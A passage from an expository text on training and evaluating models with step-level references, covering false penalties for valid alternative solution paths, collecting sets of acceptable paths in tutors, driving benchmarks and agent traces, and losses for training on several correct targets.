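A loss on the hints doesn't guarantee that the network follows them. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained the official CLRS baseline on insertion sort and logged the output loss and hint loss separately. The output loss fell quickly, but the hint loss barely fell, and the accuracy of the hint they tracked stayed low throughout. Their plot covers 1,000 training steps, a tenth of the benchmark's usual number, so the hint loss might have fallen further with more training.

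They then took 64 lists of 16 numbers and applied the final-output decoder to the hidden vectors after every step. Five lists already decoded as sorted at step 2, and 13 did at step 3. At step 4 the count was 32, half of them, and by step 10 it was 52. The reference insertion sort finished five lists at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15. (The five were presumably lists whose last number was already the largest, which should happen about one time in 16.)

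Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this "rush-to-output" behaviour and regard it as a shortcut. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova had seen similar behaviour in networks trained without hints and took it as a sign that parallel processing suits them. Which description is better depends on the task. Much of the hint loss after step 4 is probably false penalty if the task is to produce a sorted list, since the network already has what it needs. But if the task is to carry out insertion sort, the network failed, and the failure was hard to see because its outputs were correct. Early decoding can't identify the procedure the network uses, as Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge, and the decoder wasn't made for those early steps.

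### Following one path exactly

Their own model makes the shortcut very hard to take. Each number can exchange information only with its two neighbours and one shared summary node. After every step, the network must round each number's hidden vector to one of six states, such as "left side of the current comparison" or "not involved". The designers supply the result of each comparison, so the model only has to learn when to swap two neighbours and how the states should change. The training targets are the states and values recorded from one insertion sort, this time with every comparison included.

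Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the model only on lists of 16 numbers. It sorted every test list correctly at lengths 16, 64 and 128, and every intermediate state matched the reference. Sorting a random list of $n$ numbers takes $n(n-1)/4$ neighbour swaps on average, which is 60 at length 16 and 4,064 at length 128, so the model applied its learned rule thousands of times in a row without an error.

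Compared with this, the 98.7% accuracy of the network without hints is weaker than it looks, because it counts each number's pointer separately. If errors were independent, only $0.987^{64}$, or about 43%, of the 64-number lists would be entirely correct. Errors probably cluster, so the true share may be higher, but it isn't 100%.

The perfect score depended on more supervision along the path and a lot of built-in knowledge. When Mylonas and Spyropoulos removed the summary node's training signal for whether the current number has reached its slot, accuracy fell to 0%, even at length 16, although the network still had access to the same information. The result is also specific to insertion sort, and the ordinary algorithm is a better choice for anyone who only wants sorted lists. The result is useful as evidence that a network can reliably execute a prescribed procedure far beyond the lengths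 it trained on.

### When the path is the requirement

Sometimes the user wants the procedure itself. Beck and colleagues' neural debugger would be useless if it jumped straight to the right output, because the programmer is looking for the line where a variable goes wrong. There is also only one correct path in this case, so training on it doesn't penalise valid alternatives.

Recording the full state in a trace turns one long problem into many short ones. Rahmani tested CWM, a code model trained on such traces. It correctly predicted the outputs of short Python programs 85.0% of the time on one benchmark and 91.4% on another. In a harder test, a program repeatedly shuffled the values of five variables, and the model had to predict both the next line and the values after it. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles. When Rahmani supplied the correct next line each time, the model still got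 the final values right in 90% of cases after 128 shuffles, so it could track the values and had mostly failed by predicting the wrong next line.

The record has drawbacks even when it is the only right one. Traces get long, and 4.1% of the runs on the second benchmark ran out of space. The model also handles text badly. On the first benchmark, text made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. Rahmani attributes this to the way language models split text into chunks, since changing a single character can completely change the chunks.

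### Canonical forms

A designer can sometimes change the rules so that only one of many valid paths remains. *Elimination of Spurious Ambiguity in Transition-Based Dependency Parsing* (Cohen, Gómez-Rodríguez and Satta, 2012) does this for parsers, programs that work out which words in a sentence depend on which. In "dogs chase cats", both nouns depend on the verb. A parser that reads from left to right can link "dogs" to "chase" before it reads "cats", or it can read all three words and link "cats" first. Both sequences build the same tree.

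When a model assigns probabilities to sequences, this duplication can make the most probable sequence belong to a less probable tree. Suppose one tree has a probability of 0.6, split evenly between two sequences, and another has a probability of 0.4 in a single sequence. The single sequence is the most probable, because the other two have only 0.3 each. Adding up the probabilities of each tree's sequences would solve this, but for many models the sum takes too much computation.

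Several sequences of steps can build the same tree, and parser builders had usually dealt with this by picking one sequence per tree as training data. Cohen and colleagues point out that this only teaches the model to prefer that sequence, because the others remain possible when it runs. They changed the permitted steps instead. The parser makes each link as soon as it can, starting with the most accessible words, and if it skips an available link, the rules block that link permanently. They proved that, for a broad class of parsers, a parser following the new rules can still build every tree, in exactly one way.

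The same approach works for 3, 2, 1. If the rules allow a swap only at the leftmost pair that is out of order, the list must go through 321, 231, 213 and 123. The set of valid paths $V(x)$ then contains only the reference. Moving to 312 now breaks a stated rule, so marking it wrong is no longer a false penalty. A canonical form requires a rule that leaves every result reachable, and Cohen and colleagues had to prove that theirs did. It can also make learning harder if the one remaining path suits the learner as badly as heapsort suited the graph networks.

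### Hidden reasoning steps

The strongest experimental support for supervising the steps comes from models that reason in hidden vectors instead of written text. In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) used several methods to train GPT-2, a small, old language model, on grade-school word problems.

| Training of the reasoning steps | Best accuracy |
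|---|---|
| No reasoning steps | 18.7% |
| Hidden steps, final answers only | 18.7% |
| Hidden steps must predict the rest of a written solution | 31.2% |
| The same, and each must also match a fixed vector for its written step | 23.2% |
| The same, and a decoder must also recover the written step from each | 39.1% |
| Written reasoning | 43.1% |

When the model was trained only on the final answer, the hidden steps were useless. The training signal reached mainly the first of them, and their vectors drifted away from the written reasoning. Chen and colleagues got better results by gradually replacing the written steps with hidden ones, starting with the first, and training the model to write the remaining steps. This gave each hidden step a nearby target.

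The fourth and fifth rows use the same written solution as their reference, but they change accuracy in opposite directions. Matching a vector fixes every number in it, including many that have nothing to do with the problem, while recovering the text only requires the information to be there in some form. A single reference evidently does less harm when the model has some freedom in how it represents each step. Part of the fifth row's lead, though, comes from using two vectors per step, since accuracy with one was 34.9%. None of these models learned from a second correct solution, so the experiment can't show how many of the remaining errors come from having only one.

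Outcome training worked well for sorting but fails here, and one likely reason is that the outcome of a word problem contains less information. A sorted list of 16 numbers gives the network 16 pointers to learn from, all closely tied to the work it has to do, while a word problem gives it one number. Model size may matter too, and Chen and colleagues tested nothing larger than GPT-2.

### Three algebra tutors

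People also learn from step-by-step feedback, and teachers often insist on one method. In *Does supporting multiple student strategies lead to greater learning and motivation?*, Waalkens, Aleven and Taatgen (2013) built three versions of a computer tutor for linear equations that differed only in which steps they accepted.

- The strict version accepted one path. For 3*x* + 4 = *x* + 6, students had to move the *x* first and write out the subtraction.
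- The flexible version kept the standard method but let students move the terms in any order and skip the written subtraction.
- The multi-strategy version accepted any sensible step towards the solution, which meant up to 96 paths for one equation. Given 2(*x* + 1) = 4, a student could divide by 2 instead of multiplying out the bracket.

The researchers randomly assigned students about to enter grades 7 and 8 to one of the versions, which they used for two hours a day over three days, and got usable data from 57 of them. The students became better at the kinds of equation they had practised, but the three groups didn't differ significantly in learning or motivation. Yet the strict tutor marked valid steps as wrong an average of 6.67 times per student, compared with 0.75 times for the flexible one.

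Students in the multi-strategy group made little use of the extra freedom, trying another method on 4% of the simpler equations with brackets and 9% of the harder ones. Most had probably already learned the standard method at school. In the formula from the previous section, $m$, the share of correct work that matches the reference, was high, so a strict tutor had little correct work to penalize. Small variations were more common, and where students were free to choose, they moved the terms in a non-standard order in 38% of the relevant equations. The strict tutor also softened its false penalties by telling students that the step was mathematically correct but not the standard method, whereas a training loss includes no such explanation.

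With 16 to 23 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a real disadvantage of strictness. On unfamiliar types of equation, the strict group got 15% right, compared with 28% and 30% for the other groups. That gap wasn't statistically significant, and the strict group had started with the lowest scores, so strictness may not have caused it. Waalkens and colleagues still recommend accepting the small variations, since students use them and a beginner has enough real errors to deal with. The result probably applies best to learners that already prefer the recorded method, and less obviously to a language model that has read many ways to solve an equation.

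### Training on results alone

A designer can avoid falsely penalizing steps by scoring only the whole attempt. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, this requires only modestly more data than supervising each step. The usual objection is that it requires far more, because a single score doesn't show which steps were good or bad.

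Their method starts from recorded attempts, each with a total reward. It fits a function $\hat r$ that gives every step a reward, choosing it so that the rewards along each attempt add up as closely as possible to the recorded total. Any training method that needs step rewards can then use the fitted ones. The error this introduces satisfies

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

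Here $\pi$ is a policy, or a way of choosing steps. $J(\pi)$ is its true average total reward, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the estimate of that reward. $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of recorded attempts, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". If the number of steps doubles, keeping the same bound takes eight times as many attempts, so the number needed grows quickly but not exponentially.

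The proof assumes that the attempts are independent and come from a single policy, that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, and that the true reward function is among the candidates. The proof also requires good coverage. $C(\pi)$ measures coverage as the largest factor by which $\pi$ takes some step in some state more often than the recorded attempts did. If $\pi$ takes a step that never appears in the data, $C(\pi)$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The simplest version of the result requires good coverage for every policy the learner might end up with.

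Surprisingly, the theorem requires the data to cover only single steps, not whole paths. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, the recorded attempts choose at random, and the state doesn't depend on earlier choices. A policy that always takes the first option takes each of its steps twice as often as the data, so $C(\pi)$ is 2, but it follows its complete path 1,024 times as often. This advantage disappears when paths never meet again after they split. Different sequences of swaps can lead to the same list, but for a language model the state is usually the whole text so far, and only one path leads to each text. Covering the last steps of a solution then requires covering whole paths. Training on true step rewards has the same difficulty, so outcome training doesn't do worse by comparison, but the guarantee becomes weak for both.

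The theorem concerns how much information the data contain, which a particular training method may fail to extract. Jia and colleagues suggest that when step supervision does better in practice, the cause is probably the algorithm. The fading training signal in Chen and colleagues' hidden steps looks like an example. Jia and colleagues also make their comparison with true step rewards, whereas matching a reference supplies a distorted version of them, so the comparison doesn't support reference matching in particular.

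The theorem also allows full reward for a correct answer reached through faulty steps. If the total reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a reward function that gives all of the reward at the last step meets the theorem's conditions and deducts nothing for earlier mistakes.

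## Collecting the set of acceptable paths

A designer can reduce false penalties by recording more correct paths and accepting work that matches any of them. This enlarges the acceptable set $A(x)$, but it rarely includes all of $V(x)$, the set of valid paths.

### Why a complete list fails

Reversing a list by swapping neighbours shows how quickly valid paths multiply. The list 3, 2, 1 has only two shortest paths to 1, 2, 3, but longer lists have far more. Stanley (1984), in *On the Number of Reduced Decompositions of Elements of Coxeter Groups*, proved that the number of shortest paths for $n$ items is

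$$\frac{\binom{n}{2}!}{1^{\,n-1}\cdot 3^{\,n-2}\cdot 5^{\,n-3}\cdots(2n-3)^{1}}.$$

Here $\binom{n}{2}$ is the number of pairs of items, which is also the number of swaps. For four items, the formula gives 6!/(1³ · 3² · 5) = 720/45 = 16.

| Items | Swaps needed | Shortest paths | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 24 |
| 5 | 10 | 768 | 120 |
| 6 | 15 | 292,864 | 720 |
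| 7 | 21 | 1,100,742,656 | 5,040 |

For 16 items, the length of the CLRS training lists, the count has 96 digits. It also leaves out detours and all methods that use other kinds of steps.

The last column suggests saving space by storing the paths as a graph of states and moves. All 292,864 paths for six items draw on the same 720 orders and the 1,800 possible swaps between them, so the graph can hold every path without listing any. Several of the collections below use such a graph. With more items, however, the graph also becomes too large, since 16 items have about 21 trillion orders. For most tasks, a designer can collect only part of $V(x)$ and has to decide how to choose it.

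### Rating a few alternatives

One option is to ask people to judge a handful of alternatives for each problem. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this for driving. Its dataset, from the self-driving car company Waymo, has 4,021 short driving segments with rare situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a falling scooter. At the moment the driver has to react, a model proposes up to 64 ways to drive the next five seconds. Software groups these by speed and lane changes and picks a varied selection, usually fewer than 12. Human raters then choose three of these, including at least one good one, and grade them from 0 to 10. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. A path needs at least 6 points to count as safe and feasible.

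To score a new drive, the metric compares it with the three rated paths at 3 seconds and at 5 seconds. A path with rating $s$ offers

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\;0)}, \qquad d = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\; \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right).$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the drive's distances from the rated path, measured along and across the road, and the $\tau$ values are the tolerances. At speeds of 11 metres per second or more, the tolerances are 4 metres along and 1 metre across at 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds. For very slow cars, they are half as large. At each of the two times, the drive gets the highest score from any of the rated paths. The metric averages these two scores and raises any result below 4 to 4.

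Suppose a fast car stays 1.5 metres to the side of a path rated 10, with the other two paths far away. At 5 seconds it is within the tolerance and gets 10. At 3 seconds $d$ is 1.5, so it gets 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2. The average is 6.6.

The tolerance prevents false penalties for small differences, but not for a different manoeuvre. In one of the paper's examples, the rated paths either stay in the lane or change lanes, and a model that drives fast between them gets the minimum of 4. A model that turns right where every rated path turns left also gets 4. The metric gives the same score to an unrated path and a wrong one. A model can score higher by copying a path that the raters gave 5, which is below their own standard for safety, than by taking a good path that none of them rated.

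Three reference paths are still better than one. Xu and colleagues compared their rater score with the usual measure, the average distance from the single recorded drive, across 19 submitted models and found the two only mildly related. One model was among the closest to the recorded drives but had a lower rater score than most. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *NTR*, report 8.05, the highest rater score among the methods they list. It's hard to know why that score is about two points short of 10. Some of the gap will be bad driving, some will be good driving that nobody rated, and in some scenes even the best rated path scored below 10.

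Human ratings are also expensive enough that Waymo supplies them only for evaluation. The 2,037 training segments come with the recorded drive alone.

### Writing networks of variants

People can cover far more paths if they write down the parts that vary and let software combine them. Translation suits this approach because a sentence has many correct translations that differ in small, separable ways. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) built an annotation tool for writing these variants in a compact form and found that ordinary sentences have billions of correct translations. For example, if a sentence has ten places where the wording can vary and eight choices at each, an annotator writes 80 phrases and the software can combine them into 8¹⁰, or just over a billion, translations. Dreyer and Marcu also used these sets of translations to score other translations, and report that the resulting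 metric estimated accuracy better than other metrics did.

Teachers use a similar structure in *example-tracing tutors*, computer tutors that compare a student's steps with demonstrated solutions. *A New Paradigm for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Aleven, McLaren and colleagues, 2009) describes how to build one without programming. The tutor's author solves a problem in the tutor's interface, and the software records each action as a link in a graph. To add another solution, the author returns to an earlier state and continues differently. If the author forgets a reasonable path, the tutor may reject correct work.

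The tutor accepts a step if at least one recorded path matches both that step and everything the student has done so far. In one chemistry problem, two of the factors in a calculation can come in either order, and both factors start with the entry "1 mol". After that entry, the tutor treats both orders as possible until the student enters the name of the substance, which shows which order the student is using. A tutor that guessed the order after "1 mol" could mark a correct next entry as wrong.

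Authors can add acceptable paths to a graph without recording more solutions. They can let a group of steps come in any order, accept a range of numbers, or attach a formula that calculates the right entry from earlier ones. MacLellan, Harpstead and colleagues (2015), in *Authoring Tutors with Complex Solutions*, measured how much work free ordering saves in a tutor that asks students to design experiments. In one problem, students test how the heat of a burner affects melting ice by filling in three variables for each of two conditions, changing only the heat. There are eight correct designs, and the six entries can come in any of 720 orders, which makes 5,760 paths. Free ordering cut the demonstrations needed for the whole tutor, which covers a version of the problem for each variable, from 40,362 actions and almost 100 hours to 168 actions and an estimated 27 minutes.

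That estimate assumes an expert who makes no mistakes and already knows every solution. Complete projects take much longer. Aleven and colleagues collected development times for tutors that schools had used, and the larger projects took 48 to 107 hours per hour of instruction. Earlier estimates for intelligent tutors were 200 to 300 hours. Projects with an hour of instruction or less saved no time compared with those estimates. All these figures are rough and include designing the interface and testing it with students, so recording the paths accounts for only part of the time. For beginners, the extra paths may not be worth even that time, since Waalkens and colleagues' students learned about as much from a strict tutor as from a permissive one.

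In a later review, *Example-tracing Tutors*, Aleven, McLaren and colleagues say that the method is also limited to problems whose solutions branch moderately, although they often found that this was not an obstacle in practice.

MacLellan and colleagues also tried SimStudent, a program that turns demonstrations into general rules. It needed 7 demonstrations, 23 pieces of feedback and about two minutes. But it requests another demonstration only when it can't solve a problem, so once it could solve every problem one way, it requested no more. At first it learned to hold the other variables constant only at their first value, and a tutor built on those rules would have rejected a student who used the other value. The researchers noticed this gap because the rules were short enough to read, but an author might easily miss it in a larger set.

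### Searching by machine

If software can judge a complete path, it can also look for new ones. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, do this with DriveSTA, a system that learns to drive from recorded human drives and variations on them. It makes each variation by bending the recorded drive:

$$x_t(u) = e_t + b(r_t)\,u, \qquad b(r) = 6r^5 - 15r^4 + 10r^3.$$

The recorded drive has eight positions $e_t$, half a second apart. The offset $u$ is how far the last position should move, and $r_t$ runs from 0 at the first position to 1 at the last. The function $b$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the new path starts where the human started and gradually shifts towards its new end point. Moving the end point sideways changes the route, and moving it forwards or backwards changes the speed.

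The search tries 3,072 offsets per scene and increases this to 8,192 and then 32,768 if it hasn't found enough good ones. A quarter of the tries explore widely, while the rest stay close to offsets that have already scored well. A simulator drives each path through the recorded traffic and checks for collisions, leaving the road, near misses, discomfort, driving in the wrong direction and lack of progress. To enter the set, a path needs full marks on everything except progress, an overall score of at least 95 out of 100, and a motion a real car could follow. It must also differ from every path already in the set by at least 25 centimetres on average. The search stops at 32 paths per scene.

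This produced 2.61 million paths for 95,998 scenes without human review. That is about 27 per scene, roughly nine times as many as Waymo's raters grade. Another 7,265 scenes got no new paths and kept only the human drive. Among the candidates that Rao and colleagues archived, about half scored 100 and a third scored 0, which usually indicates a collision or leaving the road. Resemblance to a safe drive is therefore weak evidence that a path is safe, so identifying safe paths depends mostly on the simulator's checks.

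In 55% of the scenes with new paths, at least one of them outscored the human. When the human scored clearly lower, it was nearly always for making less progress, so the human drivers may have been more careful than the scoring rule required. Using recorded traffic is also a weakness, because the other cars can't react. A faster path may look safe only because a driver who would have braked or swerved in response carries on as recorded.

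Adding the extra paths, with the rest of the training unchanged, raised the planner's score from 93.8 to 94.4. Rao and colleagues trained each version once and reported its best result on the test benchmark, so a difference this small could partly be luck.

DriveSTA finds only bent versions of the path the human drove. If the human went straight on at a junction where turning would also have been acceptable, bending that path smoothly by a few metres is unlikely to produce the turn. Rao and colleagues list this limited range of manoeuvres as one of the system's weaknesses.

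### Merging successful runs

When no simulator can judge variations efficiently, a designer can collect paths from solvers that have already succeeded. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that repair software. The agents work on real bug reports, and a run passes if the repaired program passes its tests. *AGENTLENS* merges five passing runs on the same task into a *prefix tree*, in which runs share a path while their steps are equivalent and branch where they differ. For example, two different search commands with the same purpose count as the same step, as do two readings of largely the same lines of a file.

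Runs from an existing evaluation can be reused, but difficult tasks don't produce enough passing ones. Of 60 tasks, 47 had the five passing runs that AgentLens requires. The other 13, which the agents solved least often, have no reference.

Five runs miss many acceptable paths, even on the easier tasks. Sahoo and colleagues scored every passing run against a tree built without it, and about 53% were orderly and efficient but overlapped little with the tree. Most of these avoid a bad score because AgentLens gives more weight to whether a run moves sensibly from exploring to editing to testing, but some still get one. One agent reproduced a bug, fixed it and confirmed the fix, but its run covered only 11.3% of the reference. It scored 37 out of 100, which put it in the lowest class of passing runs, alongside agents that had succeeded by repeated guessing.

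Merging more runs would cover more solutions, but it makes the tree larger and more permissive. In a pilot study, trees of five runs separated passing from failing work slightly better than trees of two, but the results varied so much between trials that this gain may not be real. Trees of five runs exceeded the software's size limits in 10 of 41 trials, and trees of six did so in 28. Comparing a run with each stored run separately and keeping the best match separated passes from failures better than the merged tree did. The tree's advantage is that it shows where a run left the known paths.

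A collection of successes can also contain bad work. In 30 of the 47 tasks, the runs available for merging included passing runs that Sahoo and colleagues consider lucky, such as those with untested edits or partial repairs that the tests fail to catch. When they rebuilt the trees without the lucky runs, the share of passing runs in the lowest class rose from 8.3% to 9.2%. Including a careless run in the set therefore makes other careless runs look normal, though the effect is small.

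### Estimating what is missing

A designer can estimate how much a set leaves out without knowing what is missing. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, published a rule for this and credited it to Alan Turing. Collect $N$ correct solutions, sort them by path, and count the solutions whose path occurs only once. If that count is $f_1$, then

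$$\text{share of correct work outside the set} \approx \frac{f_1}{N}.$$

If 8 of 20 correct solutions each follow a path that no other solution in the sample uses, about 40% of all correct solutions follow paths outside the set.

To see why, suppose we remove one solution from the sample. The other 19 still cover its path unless that path occurred only once. If we do this for each solution in turn, the path is left uncovered 8 times out of 20, and a new solution's path should be uncovered about as often. If path $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected value of $f_1/N$ is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$, and the expected share outside the set is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N}$. These are nearly equal, so the estimate is only slightly too high on average.

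The five-item list is a good test of the rule because the true number of paths is known. If solvers choose among the 768 shortest paths at random, a sample of 20 solutions covers at most 20 paths and misses at least 97% of correct work. Nearly every path in such a sample occurs only once, so the rule's estimate of the missed share averages about 98%.

The estimate also predicts how much work it will take to keep collecting paths. At 40%, two of the next five correct solutions should need a new entry in the set, and that rate falls only as fewer common paths remain to be added.

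How low the missing share has to be depends on the learner. In the earlier formula for false penalties, $c$ is still the share of the learner's work that is correct, but $m$ becomes the share of that correct work that matches any path in the set. Missing 40% therefore means $m = 0.6$. For a learner that is right 90% of the time, 78% of the penalties would then still be false. Real errors outnumber false penalties only when $c(1-m) < 1-c$, or

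$$m > 2 - \frac{1}{c}.$$

The set must cover a third of a learner's correct work if the learner is right 60% of the time, 89% if it is right 90% of the time, and 99% if it is right 99% of the time.

Twenty solutions give only a rough estimate. In the example, the true share could easily be 20% or 60%. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same path. If every difference in wording makes a new path, each solution is unique and the estimate is 100%. If the designer distinguishes paths only by their general method, the estimate may be close to zero, but then the supervisor must also compare solutions at that level. For example, an estimate made by counting 0.4 and 2/5 as the same isn't reliable for a supervisor that compares exact lines of algebra.

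The solutions must also be independent of one another and come from the solvers whose work the supervisor will judge. Twenty solutions from one class may all follow the teacher's preferred method, in which case the estimate would be low and would apply only to that class.

### Methods that today's solvers don't use

This last condition causes the most trouble when the learner is meant to surpass the solvers who supplied the set. The Good–Turing estimate accounts for paths these solvers use too rarely to appear in the sample, but it can't account for methods they never use. Suppose a set covers 95% of the correct work of today's models, and a new model is right 99% of the time but uses an unfamiliar method for half its solutions. The set then covers less than half of the new model's correct work, and about 98% of its penalties are for correct solutions.

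Every collection method here has some form of this bias. Waymo's raters choose from an existing model's proposals, and a tutor's author can demonstrate only the solutions they think of. Rao and colleagues similarly point out that when driving systems learn from a teacher model's paths, their range can't exceed the teacher's. Their search depends less on the original solver, since it often finds paths that score higher than the human's, but it searches only near the human's path and relies on the simulator's measure of good driving.

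AgentLens includes a small measurement of the effect, in which Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the trees so that no model was scored against a tree containing its own runs. Seven of the eight models then scored lower, by up to 3.8 points out of 100, and the eighth's score stayed the same. Their ranking changed little. But all eight models date from about the same period and ran in the same software, so their solutions probably resemble one another more than they would resemble a much stronger model's.

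A designer can reduce the bias by adding new models' correct solutions as they appear. Someone first has to establish that an unfamiliar path is correct, which can't be done by comparing it with the set. Tests can do this for software repairs, though some incorrect repairs will pass by luck. For a long proof or a piece of safety research, a person may have to work through the whole solution, which becomes harder as solvers improve.

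## Training on several correct targets at once

A supervisor who only scores work can compare it with every path in the acceptable set and keep the best match. Training on the set is harder because the learner adjusts itself to lower a loss, and a loss that combines the targets poorly can be lowest for a prediction that matches none of them.

In *Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces*, Nandwani, Jindal and colleagues (2020) found that neural networks can perform very badly on problems with several right answers. They tested an existing Sudoku network trained only on puzzles with exactly one solution. It solved 96% of such puzzles but fewer than 25% of puzzles with several solutions, even though any of the solutions would have counted as correct. Puzzles with several solutions are usually easier for conventional puzzle-solving software.

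The network fills in all the cells at once, so its choice for one cell can't depend on its choice for another. That matters when the solutions are very different. A Sudoku with 16 digits filled in can have 10,000 solutions, and two of them can differ in 61 of the 81 cells.

### How two right answers become a wrong one

Nandwani and colleagues' smallest example has an answer of two cells, each 0 or 1, and two correct answers, (0,1) and (1,0). Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives to a 1 in the first cell, and $q$ the same for the second cell. The obvious way to train on both answers is to add up their losses. With the usual loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the target, the sum is

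$$-\log(1-p) - \log q - \log p - \log(1-q).$$

This loss is lowest at $p = q = 0.5$, where it equals 2.77. A network that is 99% sure of a 0 in the first cell and 99% sure of a 1 in the second gives a correct answer, but its loss is 9.23. Training therefore pushes it away from that answer and towards $p = q = 0.5$. If it then samples each cell independently, it produces (0,0) or (1,1) half the time, and both are wrong.

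The same thing happens with 3, 2, 1. If the set contains both of the shortest paths, the targets at step 2 are 231 and 312. A network that predicts each position separately learns that the first number is 2 or 3, the second is 3 or 1, and the third is 1 or 2, each with probability one half. It can therefore produce eight lists: 231, 312, 232, 211, 212, 331, 332 and 311. Only the first two are real intermediate states, so three in four predictions are missing a number. Step 3 has the same problem, and the two steps must also belong to the same path, so only 2 of the 64 combinations (about 3%) give a valid path.

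For a network that outputs plain numbers and trains on squared error, the best prediction for step 2 is the average of the two lists (2.5, 2, 1.5) rather than either list.

### Four losses over a set

Nandwani and colleagues compare several ways to train on a set of targets. Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the network gives to a complete target $y$, and let $\ell(y) = -\log P(y)$ be the loss on that target alone. With every sum and minimum running over the acceptable set $A(x)$, the main options are

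$$L_{\text{sum}} = \sum_y \ell(y), \qquad L_{\text{total}} = -\log \sum_y P(y),$$

$$L_{\text{min}} = \min_y \ell(y), \qquad L_{\text{select}} = \sum_y w(y)\,\ell(y).$$

In the last formula, a second network supplies the weights $w(y)$, which add up to 1.

Each training update moves the network towards the targets, and the four losses differ in how they weight those targets. The summed loss weights them all equally. The total-probability loss weights each target in proportion to the probability the network already gives it. The minimum loss uses only the closest target, and in learned selection the second network sets the weights.

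The summed loss is also a poor measure of error. Suppose a puzzle has five recorded solutions and the loss counts how many of them the answer fails to match. A correct answer has a loss of 4, and a wrong one has a loss of 5. With the minimum, these losses become 0 and 1. Nandwani and colleagues prove that this kind of minimum loss measures the true error rate correctly as the data grow, provided that the set of recorded solutions contains every correct answer.

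The total-probability loss depends only on the total probability the network gives to the set of correct answers. In the two-cell example, it is 0.69 for the even split and 0 for a network that puts all its probability on either answer. At exactly the even split, though, the gradients towards the two answers cancel, so training doesn't change the network. Nandwani and colleagues conclude that this loss has the same weakness as the sum when a network predicts its cells independently. The weakness is much milder in this example, because a slight preference for either answer is enough for training to move the network away from the even split.

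An untrained network gives any particular Sudoku grid a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷⁸, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use to represent. The software therefore has to work with logarithms and factor out the largest probability before adding the probabilities of the correct grids.

The minimum loss avoids the blend by selecting one target, but it can select an unhelpful one. Nandwani and colleagues illustrate this with ten training examples on a line. The learner places a boundary and answers 0 on one side and 1 on the other.

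- Five examples at position 1 require the answer 1.
- One example at −2 also requires the answer 1.
- Four examples at −1 accept either answer.

Answering 1 everywhere would be right for all ten examples. But if the learner starts with its boundary at 0 and answers 0 to the left of it, the minimum loss treats 0 as the target for the four flexible examples, because 0 is the learner's current answer for them. Those four outweigh the single example at −2, so the boundary settles at −0.55 and the example at −2 stays wrong.

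Learned selection, which Nandwani and colleagues call SelectR, can escape this kind of trap. The second network takes the first network's current answer and the list of targets as input, and gives each target a probability. Its reward is the number of cells in which the target agrees with the first network's answer, so it tends to favour targets that are easy to learn. Unlike the minimum, it can give weight to targets other than the closest. In the example, giving some weight to the answer 1 at −1 could let the boundary move past −2. A simpler variant drops the second network and uses the first network's own probabilities as the weights.

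### What the choice of loss is worth

The experiments used the queens puzzle, Futoshiki and Sudoku. In the queens puzzle, the network completes a chessboard so that no queen attacks another. Futoshiki is a number grid with "greater than" and "less than" signs between some cells. For puzzles with several solutions, the table gives the percentage that each network solved, averaged over three runs. An answer counted only if the whole grid was valid.

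| Training method | Queens | Futoshiki | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed loss | 55.3 | 15.0 | 9.1 |
| One fixed solution per puzzle | 61.1 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| Only puzzles with a single solution | 66.9 | 19.1 | 66.4 |
| Total-probability loss | 75.8 | 69.3 | 76.6 |
| Minimum loss | 77.2 | 70.4 | 76.9 |
| Weights from the network's own probabilities | 79.5 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Learned selection | 79.7 | 71.6 | 81.7 |

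The second row gives the results of training on a single reference. Compared with it, the first row shows that simply adding more references made little difference or did harm. Half of the Sudoku training puzzles had several solutions, and the network did far better when Nandwani and colleagues discarded those puzzles than when they trained it on them with either method.

Most of the improvement comes from no longer summing over the targets. Learned selection beat the minimum loss by between 1.2 and 4.8 points, but it requires training a second network. The minimum loss takes one extra line of code and is probably sensible to try first.

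The gains also extended to some puzzles with only one solution. Learned selection solved 78.0% of these puzzles in Futoshiki, compared with 65.6% for the summed loss. In Sudoku, all the methods solved between 87.5% and 89.2%.

These results didn't require training on every correct solution. The Sudoku puzzles with several solutions had about 14 on average, and the training data included at most five for each puzzle. However, every method did worse on puzzles with more solutions, and training on an incomplete set still penalizes some correct solutions.

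### Choosing a target for each step or for the whole path

Nandwani and colleagues trained on final answers. A designer who wants to use the minimum loss on intermediate states has another decision to make, which is whether to choose the closest target separately at each step or once for the whole path. With $r$ for a recorded path and $s$ for the learner's, the two versions satisfy

$$\sum_t \min_{r \in A(x)} \ell(r_t, s_t) \;\le\; \min_{r \in A(x)} \sum_t \ell(r_t, s_t).$$

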